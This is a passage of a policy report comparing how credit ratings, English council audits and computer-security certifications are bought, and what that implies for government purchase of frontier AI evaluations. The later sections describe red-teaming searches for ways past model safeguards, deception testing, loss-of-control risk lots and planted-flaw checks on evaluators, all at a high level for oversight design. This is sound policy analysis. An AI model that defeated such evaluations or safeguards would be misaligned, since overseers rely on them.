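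A rating agency that borrowers pay may do better work when it has a rival that they don't pay. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the company's credit risk. Egan-Jones played a role a little like that of the engineering colleges in Gujarat, though it presumably didn't pick companies at random.

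Investors have their own interests too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rating agency, in 2013, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it didn't know whether its subscribers stood to gain or lose from particular securities, but in some cases its staff did know. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want those yields but must hold more capital against low-rated bonds. A government that paid for AI evaluations could also be biased, for example if it wanted its country's leading developer to look safe.

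*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) finds in a theoretical model that ratings paid for by investors are more accurate but don't take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from them without paying. Public money would solve that problem, because taxpayers can't avoid paying their share in the same way.

### A board to choose the rating agency

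After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from bond issuers. Agencies had given top grades to many bonds backed by bundles of risky mortgages, and their issuers had been free to shop around for an agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to create a board, overseen by the SEC, that would choose the agency for the first rating of each such bond. The issuer would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings from agencies it preferred.

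In the final Dodd–Frank Act, Congress replaced the proposal with an instruction to the SEC to study it. The SEC reported in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never set up the board, so there are no results to show whether central assignment would have improved ratings. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that agencies would not become accurate just because issuers stopped choosing and paying them. The Gujarat researchers reached a similar view about pollution auditors, which is why they added re-checks and a bonus.

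### Re-checking an AI evaluation

The re-checks in Gujarat were possible because pollution is fairly easy to measure twice. An air sample usually takes 30 to 45 minutes, the colleges used the same equipment as the auditors, and the law set a limit to compare the result with. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor whose readings were always lower than the colleges' was easy to spot.

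Some AI evaluations could work much the same way. A second evaluator could run the same capture-the-flag exercises on the same version of a model, with the same tools and time limits, and compare the scores. That would expose an evaluator that had invented its results or skipped half the exercises. But there is no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release, so two evaluators could get the same score and still disagree about what the developer should do.

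Re-checking is harder when evaluators search for ways around a model's safeguards. If a second team gets the model to help with a dangerous pathogen and the first team did not, the first team may have been careless or unlucky. If neither team succeeds, the government still can't be sure the model is safe. The second search can also cost as much as the first, so re-checking a fifth of the work could add about a fifth to the bill.

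Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the buyer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government could plant known flaws in a test model and count how many each evaluator finds. Suppose a careful evaluator finds 60 per cent of such flaws and a careless one finds 20 per cent. One miss is weak evidence of carelessness, since even the careful evaluator misses four in ten. With ten planted flaws, the careful evaluator would find about six and the careless one about two, a large enough gap to base a bonus on. The test would measure only how well evaluators find the kinds of flaw somebody had thought to plant, and the government would need a model it was allowed to alter.

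Assigning evaluators centrally, as some AI proposals would, is the easier part of the Gujarat package to copy. Auditees would no longer choose and pay their auditors, but the government would still need a way to tell whether the evaluators had done the work. The engineering colleges could re-check an audit by visiting the factory and sampling its chimney emissions, whereas an evaluator re-checking a frontier model needs the developer to grant access again, to the same version and on the same terms.

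## England's local audits, bought almost entirely by one body

Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their auditors but still left them to buy the audits. England went further with its councils, police and fire services: for about 99 per cent of them, one body chooses the auditor, signs the contract and sets the fee. This is the closest existing case to a sole public buyer of audits, and it went badly. In 2022 the buyer had to accept prices two and a half times as high as before for the next five years of audits. Only 1 per cent of these organisations published their audited accounts for 2022/23 on time.

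### The Audit Commission and its successor

English law requires an outside auditor to check each council's accounts every year and report on whether the council has proper arrangements for getting value for money. From 1983 a national public body, the Audit Commission, ran this system. It set the standards, appointed the auditors and did about 70 per cent of the audits with its own staff. Private firms did the rest under contract. *Administrative Paralysis*, by Brackley, Jose and colleagues, reports that auditors finished over 95 per cent of the work on time.

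The commission knew from its own work what an audit cost, and it could presumably give its staff more audits if private firms asked for too much. Its many critics thought it was bureaucratic and heavy-handed. The coalition government elected in 2010 decided to abolish it. Ministers expected a competitive market to save councils £50 million a year, and later raised the estimate to £100 million. The commission's auditors and all their work moved to private firms in 2012/13, and the commission closed in 2015.

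Councils could now appoint their own auditors, but few wanted to. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents them, set up a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) to appoint auditors for them. PSAA puts five years of audits out to tender at a time and assigns an auditor to each organisation that joins its scheme. The audited organisations pay the fees. *Lessons Learned Review* (Machin, Austin and Herbert, 2023), a study for PSAA, found that councils joined to be sure of getting an auditor, save themselves work and benefit from PSAA's buying power. Only five organisations initially stayed out.

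PSAA had fewer resources and powers than the commission. It employed no auditors, and other bodies wrote the auditors' code, licensed the firms and inspected their work.

### Cheaper audits, then late ones

Fees fell as private firms took over, and again when the firms bid for PSAA's first contracts in 2017, a tender in which price counted for half the marks. Councils' average standard fee in 2018/19 was about a third of its 2011/12 level, calculated from the later rises that Brackley and colleagues report. Some of this drop came from closing the commission, whose running costs the old fees had helped to cover. Brackley and colleagues also think firms bid low because they expected simple, low-risk work.

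In 2020 the Redmond Review, conducted independently for the government, found that fees were at least 25 per cent lower than a proper audit required. Fees would therefore have had to rise by at least a third to reach the right level.

The cheaper audits arrived on time at first. The National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023) reports that 97 per cent of accounts for 2015/16 met the deadline. The share was 45 per cent for 2019/20, 9 per cent for 2020/21, 12 per cent for 2021/22 and 1 per cent for 2022/23. The government moved the deadline several times, so the years aren't strictly comparable. But giving auditors up to four months to finish the 2021/22 accounts, compared with two the year before, barely helped.

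By September 2023 the backlog had reached 918 sets of accounts, according to the UK government's *Local audit reform* (2025). Some councils went as long as five years without audited accounts. Several councils, including Birmingham and Nottingham, were running out of money at the time, which was when they most needed an outsider to check their books.

### A tender with too few bids

In 2022, PSAA had to buy the next five years of audits. Firms were reluctant, so it cut the weight of price in scoring bids from 50 to 20 per cent and offered smaller packages of work to attract newcomers. Machin and colleagues report that the first bids still covered only about 90 per cent of the work. PSAA had a legal duty to find an auditor for every organisation in its scheme, and there was no public auditor to take the rest, so it could hardly turn down an expensive bid. After further rounds, it secured almost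 all the capacity it wanted.

Machin and colleagues contacted 11 audit firms for their review. Six had won contracts, two had chosen not to bid, and three had talked to PSAA beforehand but never took part. Firms that had stayed out or failed to win gave many reasons, including bad publicity, councils' poor accounts, slow payment and being unable to resign from an audit. One said that "no acceptable price was high enough for us to participate". Firms that bid had to name a price without knowing which councils they would get, and some charged more to cover that risk.

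The tender brought in three firms that weren't already working for PSAA, but two others left. The two largest firms' share of the market fell from 70 to 59 per cent. PSAA had wanted no firm to have more than 34 per cent, but the largest ended up with 36.

PSAA told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150 per cent, depending on how much work the first year involved. It later said the increase was "not something we can negotiate". But half the organisations that answered Machin and colleagues' survey were satisfied with their fees, and some accepted that the old ones had been too low.

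### How 151 per cent became 238

Brackley and colleagues found that PSAA's standard fees rose by an average of 238 per cent between 2022/23 and 2023/24. PSAA reported a rise of 151 per cent. Both figures are right, but they are calculated from different starting fees.

Suppose a council's standard fee was £80,000 in 2022/23, and its auditor also had to do £28,000 of extra work every year. Some of that work was new, and the firm was already charging separately for the rest. PSAA first added the extra work to the standard fee, making it £108,000. It then applied the firms' new prices, which were 151 per cent higher, bringing the fee to about £271,000. That is 239 per cent more than the original £80,000. Higher prices explain about 85 per cent of the increase in this example, close to the 84 per cent in PSAA's own illustration.

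The hourly rate for an audit director rose from £165 to £414. The year before, the public audit bodies in Scotland and Wales had charged almost the same as English firms, but the new English rate was more than double theirs. Some of the largest fee increases were for councils in financial trouble. Woking's standard fee rose by 620 per cent, and Birmingham's rose above £1 million.

Brackley and colleagues think this price rise looks like a reward for failure. It looks less extreme over a longer period, because the new fees were 35 per cent higher than in 2011/12 and general prices had risen by about as much. After inflation, councils were paying roughly what they had paid under the commission, although the commission's audits had arrived on time. The rise was still much larger than the increase of a third that would have met the Redmond Review's minimum in 2020. The difference probably reflects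 partly riskier work and partly the firms' strong position in the tender. PSAA had no audit staff of its own, so it could not compare the bids with in-house costs.

### Scotland, Wales and the NHS

Scotland and Wales kept public auditors. Audit Scotland, a public body, rotates each council's audit between its own staff and a private firm, while Audit Wales has audited every Welsh council itself since 2020/21. Brackley and colleagues compared how quickly auditors finished their work in England, Scotland and Wales.

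| Country | 2022/23 audits finished on time | 2022/23 audits finished by June 2024 | Average delay, 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1% | 32% | 296 days |
| Scotland | 19% | 87–88% | 45 days |
| Wales | 50% | 86–91% | 99 days |

Scotland and Wales have ranges because Brackley and colleagues' summary gives 88 and 91 per cent, while their detailed figures imply 87 and 86. The average delays exclude audits that were still unfinished, so England's true average is longer. Most Scottish audits were late too, but usually by weeks, whereas a late English audit could take more than a year. England was also slower before the pandemic.

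Public auditors in Scotland and Wales raised their fees much less. Between 2011/12 and 2023/24 the average fee rose by about 12 per cent in Scotland and 17 per cent in Wales, although part of the Welsh figure is an estimate. The average Welsh audit now costs less than the average English one, even though auditors in Wales look more closely at whether councils provide value for money.

NHS hospital trusts in England, by contrast, buy their own audits from private firms. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, found in its *NHS Audit Market Study Final Report* (2025) that 82 per cent of NHS providers' audits for 2023/24 were on time. Average fees had risen by 163 per cent in five years, from £70,000 to £185,000, so having many buyers didn't keep prices down. Of the NHS bodies that answered a survey, 87 per cent were worried about how few auditors they could choose from next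 time.

NHS trusts' audit fees rose in steps, presumably because their contracts end at different times. PSAA's standard fees rose by 19 per cent during its first contracts and then more than tripled in one year. The tripling exaggerates the jump in what councils paid, because firms could charge more than the standard fee for extra work. Among councils with completed audits, the share paying more than the standard fee rose from 36 per cent in 2018 to 91 per cent in 2023. Even so, a buyer that replaces all its contracts at once can find out very late that its prices are too low.

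The FRC attributes the NHS's more timely audits partly to simpler accounts, capable finance teams and more central support, so they don't show that many buyers are better than one.

### Why the system broke down

Low fees are the most obvious explanation, and they fit what happened in 2022, when firms wanted much more money or didn't bid. But auditors met 97 per cent of deadlines for 2015/16, several years after private firms had taken over and fees had started to fall, so the damage may have taken time. The NAO reports a shortage of experienced auditors, and most of the senior auditors who could sign off a council's accounts were over 50.

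The audits also became more demanding. After the collapse of Carillion, a large government contractor, and other corporate failures, the FRC examined auditors' work more closely. Firms spent longer checking the value of councils' property and pensions, and Brackley and colleagues think the firms delayed signing the riskiest accounts. Firms that audit the NHS also named tougher standards and reporting rules as the main reason for higher fees. PSAA had agreed its prices before much of this extra work arose.

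Council accounts are hard to audit in any case. Since 2010/11 councils have followed international accounting standards, which can mean estimating the value of buildings and other assets that have no real market. In the UK government's consultation, 68 per cent of respondents said that some parts of the accounts took more effort than they were worth. This difficulty helps explain why council audits are slower than NHS ones, but it can't explain the gap between England and Scotland, because councils in both follow the same accounting code.

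The loss of the commission's own auditors fits that gap better. Scotland and Wales kept public auditors and had shorter delays, though they also have far fewer councils and kept stronger central control of the system. England's public auditors moved to the private firms in 2012/13, which may be why the trouble took years to appear. But England immediately lost the option of sending the work elsewhere if those firms wouldn't do it.

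No single body was in charge of local audit when the delays began. The Redmond Review found that six organisations had a part in overseeing it. The FRC could demand more thorough audits and PSAA could arrange the contracts, but neither could decide how much delay the extra checking was worth. PSAA's legal role was to monitor contracts, and it had no formal duty to attract more firms to the market.

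PSAA also had little power over firms that delivered audits late. Under its first contracts, auditors billed councils every quarter, so a council could pay the full fee before it got a finished audit. The new contracts tie payment to stages of the work, but Brackley and colleagues point out that a firm gets its last payment when the audit is 75 per cent complete. A buyer could tie payment to deadlines, because a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a careless search for errors. But PSAA had few bidders, and harsher terms might have driven some away.

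The LGA says there is no easy explanation for the crisis, and the evidence supports that view. Low fees and a shrinking pool of experienced auditors probably left firms with no spare capacity, so they couldn't cope when the pandemic and stricter inspections added to the work. The higher fees aren't a clean test of this explanation because they began with the 2023/24 accounts, just as the government was forcing an end to unfinished audits.

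### Clearing the backlog

The government elected in 2024 quickly cleared most of the backlog by setting legal cut-off dates, known as backstops. An auditor who hasn't finished by then issues a disclaimer saying they can't give an opinion on the accounts, so the public learns very little about whether the figures are right. By April 2025 about 95 per cent of councils and other local bodies had published accounts for every year up to 2022/23.

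The missing checks also affect the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of the whole public sector. In June 2026 the NAO said for the third year running that it couldn't give an opinion on them because it lacked assurance about English councils (Public Finance, *NAO disclaims Whole of Government Accounts opinion again because of local audit*, 2026). The government is paying for extra audit work to help councils rebuild that assurance.

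A new public body, the Local Audit Office, opened on 1 December 2026. Eichler (2026), in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, reports that it will take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027. It will appoint auditors, set fees, write the code and oversee quality, which reunites much of the work the government split up when it closed the commission. Ministers can also ask it to examine organisations whose accounts are repeatedly late or poor. Councils will lose the option of appointing their own auditor, so the Local Audit Office will by law be the only buyer of their audits.

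The office won't be able to negotiate new contracts with the firms for some time. It will inherit PSAA's contracts, which now run until 2030, according to the UK government's *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025). The office can employ its own auditors or set up a publicly owned company to do audits, but the government deferred that choice until after the launch. In the consultation, 62 per cent of respondents wanted some public auditors. Respondents most commonly suggested starting them with 20 to 25 per cent of the work, while Brackley and colleagues want to return to the commission's 70/30 split.

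Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the Local Audit Office, told MPs in June 2026 that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*). The government doesn't expect a quick recovery either. On 30 November it began consulting on deadlines for publishing accounts up to 2029/30 (MHCLG, 2026, *Overhauling the local audit system*).

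### A buyer that couldn't refuse

PSAA bought nearly every council audit, but the firms had other customers, since the same auditors can check the accounts of companies or hospitals. Deloitte and BDO both gave up council audits but still audit NHS bodies. Of the 104 senior auditors licensed to sign off local audits in 2025, 90 had signed off an NHS audit in the past year. As the bargaining model predicts, firms with good work elsewhere could compare PSAA's fees with what other clients paid and hold out for more.

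PSAA also couldn't threaten to leave a council unaudited. A national health payer can refuse one expensive cancer drug and spend the money on other patients, but PSAA had to find an auditor for every council in its scheme, and the firms knew this when they set their prices.

Public auditors would have helped with both problems. The first bids in 2022 left about a tenth of the audits uncovered, so a public team able to do that many could have filled the gap. A larger team would have let PSAA reject the most expensive bids, and firms that expected this might have asked for less. Public auditors could also have warned PSAA that its fees no longer covered the work. Audit Wales shows that a public body can do all the audits itself, though it has only 22 councils to cover.

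Such a team needs steady work even in years when private firms are cheap, and closing it then looks like an easy saving, as it did in 2010. Rebuilding one takes longer than closing it, because a new public auditor has to recruit from the same small group of people as the firms. Some respondents to the government's consultation worried that mixing public and private auditors could destabilise the market and make the two compete.

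A sole public buyer of AI evaluations would have a similar problem, since evaluators' staff could work for developers instead. The UK's AI Security Institute already employs people who test frontier models, which would give the UK an initial advantage that PSAA lacked. But English councils' auditors were late even though councils have to accept an audit every year. AI developers can refuse access unless a law requires them to grant it, however many testers the government employs.

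## Security testing of computer products by competing laboratories

A company that wants a security certificate for a firewall or a smart card can usually pick its own laboratory, negotiate the fee and go abroad if the laboratories at home are too strict. English councils, by contrast, have to accept the auditor chosen for them. Companies had no choice of laboratory in the United States in the 1980s, when government staff tested the products.

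### The Orange Book

*New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes a bargain that the US Defense Department made with the computer industry in late 1980. Companies would pay to make their operating systems secure. The government would test them for free, and products that passed could be sold to any agency without further checks. The department published its criteria in August 1983 in what became known as the Orange Book. A centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) did the testing.

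Each grade in the Orange Book added requirements to those of the grade below. The yearly figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat tests of new versions.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Basic control over who can open a file | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, plus a record of what each user did | 32 |
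| B1 | Labels that stop secret data reaching people without clearance | 28 |
| B2 | A search for hidden leaks, and attempts to break in | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamper-resistant core that handles security | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design is secure | 4 |

An evaluation could take two or three years, according to Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook. In 1990 the centre was finishing about five a year, and one of its staff told a National Academies committee, "We don't speed things up." The committee's study, *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, reports that ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product, and that many of the testers had little experience of complex systems.

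The testers had the final say on what the criteria meant. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's access-control program RACF as the kind of product that would earn a C2 rating. In 1984 RACF got only a C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the computer down too much, but a competing product prevented it and got a C2. Testers also demanded design documents that the Orange Book didn't require at the lower grades. Lipner recalls vendors hiring people to write documents that satisfied the testers but were of no use to the programmers. IBM and other vendors couldn't take their products to a more lenient laboratory, because American agencies didn't recognise any.

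### What agencies actually bought

In July 1987 a federal committee told agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive data, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors responded slowly. The centre had completed 20 evaluations by the end of 1990, and it completed 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. Most large vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy one that hadn't been through evaluation. The features that C2 required are common today, although Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

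Products with higher grades sold badly. Banks and other businesses didn't want B1's labels, although the centre had expected them to. IBM built a B2 operating system and then gave it away to a consultancy. Government agencies were inconsistent about requiring security. The National Academies committee looked at 30 government tenders from 1989, of which 13 specified official security standards and five had no security requirements. An Air Force office dropped C2 from a tender for personal computers because no suitable machine met it.

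Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. A company could add a log of users' actions to its standard operating system and spread the cost across all its customers. Redesigning the system around military secrecy would have made sense only if the military had bought enough copies.

Towards the end, the government approved commercial laboratories to do the testing for a fee. The testing took them about a year, according to *Evaluating Systems*, a set of slides for a computer security textbook.

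### How the Common Criteria works

European countries had meanwhile set up a shared scheme in which vendors hired licensed commercial laboratories. The American centre accepted only American vendors, and neither side accepted the other's results, so a company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In October 1998 the US, Canada, France, Germany and the UK agreed to recognise one another's certificates under a single standard, the Common Criteria, which mostly follows the European model.

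The vendor first writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against which threats and on what assumptions. The vendor also chooses one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level determines how closely the laboratory examines the product, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product. Commercial products rarely go above EAL4. The laboratory then checks the product against the target and sends its report to a government body, which reviews it and issues the certificate. In the US, that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), set up by the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

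A "protection profile" can set the requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls, but vendors didn't have to use one. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme, found that a vendor could choose among ten US laboratories and negotiate the price. By then 22 countries accepted certificates up to EAL4, and nine of them issued their own.

### Choosing the claims, the laboratory and the country

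Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to several governments in 2010. It trusts the part that blocks unwanted traffic but is less sure about the web page that administrators use to change the settings. It writes a security target that covers the blocking and assumes that only trusted people can reach the web page. The laboratory therefore never tests whether an outsider could break in through that page.

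The company then asks several laboratories for quotes. Anderson says that vendors look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. He describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult, Dutch ones as average and Spanish ones as easy, and says an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. The company chooses a Spanish laboratory. If the laboratory finds a flaw in the way the firewall resets passwords, the company may be able to leave it unrepaired and remove that feature from the evaluation, as GAO found vendors could do in the American scheme. The company receives an EAL4 certificate that Germany accepts alongside those from its own laboratories.

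Anderson's ranking of countries is expert opinion, and he doesn't cite a trial in which several laboratories tested the same product. But vendors have certainly narrowed their claims. Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated as a workstation without disks, which few customers would have used.

They also describe a government using a foreign laboratory to get the result it wanted. In the late 1990s France wanted a European standard for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French design was insecure. France wrote a protection profile that suited its own manufacturers and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to either drop its objection or say that a laboratory it had licensed was wrong, and it dropped the objection.

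Governments were supposed to prevent this by taking licences away from careless laboratories. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, knew of no laboratory that had had its licence revoked, while laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business. A vendor that knows which laboratory is lenient can hire that one, and doesn't have to hire several and publish only the most favourable report.

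Some vendors avoided the government's review. British banks described the terminals where shoppers type their PINs as "Common Criteria evaluated". Murdoch and colleagues found they could record PINs from one model by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. A licensed laboratory had evaluated that model, but nobody had sent the report to the government for certification, and the banks' trade body wouldn't name the laboratory. GCHQ, the British agency in charge of the scheme, took no responsibility because it had never certified the terminals.

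### The case for one certificate

Mutual recognition saves a lot of repeated work. A company that sells to five governments pays for one evaluation where it might once have needed five. Without mutual recognition, a small company might not have entered some of those markets. Agencies also get more choice. In February 2006 they could pick from 247 products on the international list, compared with 127 on the American one.

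Vendor-paid laboratories find faults. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every product had some, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, though 10 complained that the list of evaluated products didn't have the latest versions.

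These are the opinions of people inside the scheme. NIAP had no figures on how many flaws its laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and one of the scheme's main critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound and that evaluation did some good, but not enough to justify the cost.

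The American buying rule increased the supply of evaluated products but gave vendors less reason to aim for a high evaluation level. From July 2002, agencies had to choose evaluated products for national security systems, and the American list of these products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 four years later. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that agencies found such rules fairly easy to evade, and that a vendor had little to gain from being evaluated at a higher level than its competitors.

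### Fixed profiles and narrower recognition

In early 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and that it would test only specific features, using methods set out in advance. Later that year the member countries also limited which of one another's certificates they would accept. To be accepted, a certificate now has to follow a profile the countries have agreed on or be at one of the two lowest assurance levels.

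The first of these shared profiles appeared in 2015. Companies in an industry write one for each type of product, with help from governments and academics. If the firewall profile covers the administrators' web page, the company in the example can't leave it out. A laboratory also has less room to be lenient when it has to run a prescribed test.

Companies now have a reason to fight over the profile instead. Anderson thinks vendors outside Europe have completely captured the process. He points to certified fax machines that don't encrypt anything and merely work as fax machines should. He says smart-card makers in Europe pushed for a rule that products be developed on computers cut off from the internet, which is a nuisance for rivals that rely on cloud services. But he credits a committee of European intelligence agencies with keeping smart-card evaluations honest for a time.

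Anderson counted 1,472 certified products in 2020, a year after the UK withdrew. In February 2025, a single EU scheme based on the Common Criteria replaced EU countries' national schemes. Every member state must accept its certificates, and vendors still choose and pay the laboratory.

### Cryptographic modules and their queue

The US has a stricter buying rule for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. Since the 1990s, the FIPS 140 standard has specified what a module must do at each of four levels. The vendor also chooses and pays a private laboratory here, but NIST publishes the requirements, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, and NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

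Commercial suppliers have adapted to this rule. In a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) counted 243 modules from about 100 vendors in testing that September. The widely used programming language Go now comes with a separate cryptographic module intended for validation, which programmers can turn on with a setting, according to an early 2026 update from Geomys. The rule affects other customers less when the validated module is optional, because programmers with no government clients can leave it off.

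A validated module can also be part of an insecure product. IBM's 4758, a device that guards banks' keys, was validated at the highest level. Its case had layers of mesh and sensors to detect tampering, but the evaluation left out the software that enforced the banks' rules on using keys. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could get the device to make two weak keys, find both by trying every possibility, and combine them into one key that the device accepted as strong. The device would then export the bank's keys, encrypted with a key that the attacker knew. In 2001, finding the weak keys took two days.

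Reports from every laboratory queue for review by the same small group of government staff. NIST began taking modules under a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. Only 19 had finished by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, and NIST offered provisional certificates to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. Lawlor reports that these certificates didn't shorten the wait much. In September 2025 the government's list had 236 modules, and the programme had about 15 people.

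NIST aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and clear it by the middle of 2026. It missed the first target for at least one Intel module, which joined the list in June 2025. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the module waited 250 days for its review to start and reached the final stage in May 2026, 341 days after joining the list. NIST is trying to automate part of the work. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, a post by a company that sells such modules, says NIST has kept working to reduce the backlog.

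Delays now put more of vendors' sales at risk. On 21 September 2026 all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, became "historical", so agencies shouldn't include those modules in new purchases. A vendor whose replacement is still in the queue could lose government sales through no fault of its own. Vendors are still submitting new modules for testing, and NIST's *IUT List*, updated on 28 November 2026, includes one from the chipmaker AMD.

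More laboratories wouldn't shorten this queue. NIAP had a similar problem in 2005, when it lost about ten of the people who checked laboratories' reports and needed one to two years to train each replacement. A government that hired many AI evaluators would also need enough experts of its own to read their reports.

Anderson says that neither FIPS 140 nor the Common Criteria can cope with products that get security patches every month. The vendor must sell either the version the laboratory tested, which has a known vulnerability, or a patched version that nobody has evaluated. AI developers also change their models after release, so a certificate for one version could go out of date just as quickly.

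### Who set the requirements

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) predicted much of this before the Common Criteria existed. It argued that a few fixed packages of requirements strongly influence the market, because buyers copy them into their tenders and vendors build products to match. Vendors free to assemble their own packages might include elaborate access controls but no record of who used them, and many buyers wouldn't notice. With fixed packages, however, a vendor gets no credit for a good idea that isn't in them.

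C2 and FIPS 140 were both fixed sets of security requirements. Agencies had orders to buy products that met them, so vendors changed what they sold. Under the early Common Criteria, vendors wrote much of the set themselves, and mutual recognition made a lenient laboratory's verdict count in strict countries too. Shared profiles have since taken away much of vendors' freedom to write their own requirements, but vendors will still choose the laboratory for as long as they pay for the evaluation.

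The NSA's centre had already removed that choice in the 1980s. It wrote the criteria, did the testing and charged vendors nothing. This is about as close as computer security has come to having a sole public buyer of evaluations. The centre's testers could insist on more documents and refuse IBM a C2 rating, but they couldn't make a company build a more secure computer that too few customers wanted. In 1990 Digital Equipment, then one of the largest American computer makers, cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system because it didn't expect to sell enough units.

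## What the present market for frontier-model evaluations shows

The National Security Agency, whose staff graded operating systems in the 1980s, now has a similar job with AI models. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which new models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before other outsiders do. The US civilian testing centre has $10 million a year, yet developers have held back models at the government's request. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times as much money but couldn't get Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026.

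### A few hundred specialists

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people outside the developers worked full-time on evaluating frontier models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, reported over 100 technical staff, or about a third of the field if "a few hundred" means 300. Most private evaluators are nonprofits with a single speciality. SecureBio, for example, tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

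The supply has probably grown since then, as consultancies such as Accenture have moved into evaluation. But consultancies have to train evaluators or recruit them from the same few hundred people.

Evaluators and developers nearly always negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each job. The contract sets out what the evaluator may test, how much access it gets and what it may publish. Regulators rarely see these contracts. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. A reader of a favourable result therefore can't tell whether the developer tried other evaluators first or softened the criticism.

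Even testing a model from outside, by sending it questions over the internet, can go wrong. The developer may allow so few questions an hour that testing is very slow, or update the model partway through. When its computers are busy, it may switch to a weaker version without telling anyone. An evaluator that doesn't know which version it tested can't repeat the test. Developers also often decline to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, so the next model may score well because it was trained on them.

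METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes have had deeper access in pilots, such as seeing some models' written reasoning or testing versions without the usual refusals. These pilots were voluntary, and an evaluator that wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with its developer. Brundage and colleagues think this pressures evaluators to leave out damaging findings. The pressure would apply even to an evaluator paid entirely by a government.

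### The EU's €9 million tender

The European Commission is the clearest example of a government buying evaluation work from private organisations. In 2025 its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, sought outside help worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission split the work into six lots. Five cover specific dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

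*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI will do the work over three years with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. It is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

If all six lots run for three years, the tender is worth about €3 million a year, or about €0.5 million for the average lot. That would pay for four specialists, assuming each costs €125,000 a year including overheads, and six organisations are sharing the weapons lot. The lots may differ in size, and the EU also spends money on evaluation through the AI Office's own staff. But the tender is far too small to make evaluators depend on the Commission as a customer.

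The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official tender notice, lists what the contractors must do. They will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each danger could arise and how capable a model would have to be to cause it. They will build tests that only the Commission can see, which makes it hard for developers to train their models to pass them. They will write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. On request, they will attack models' safeguards or run "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

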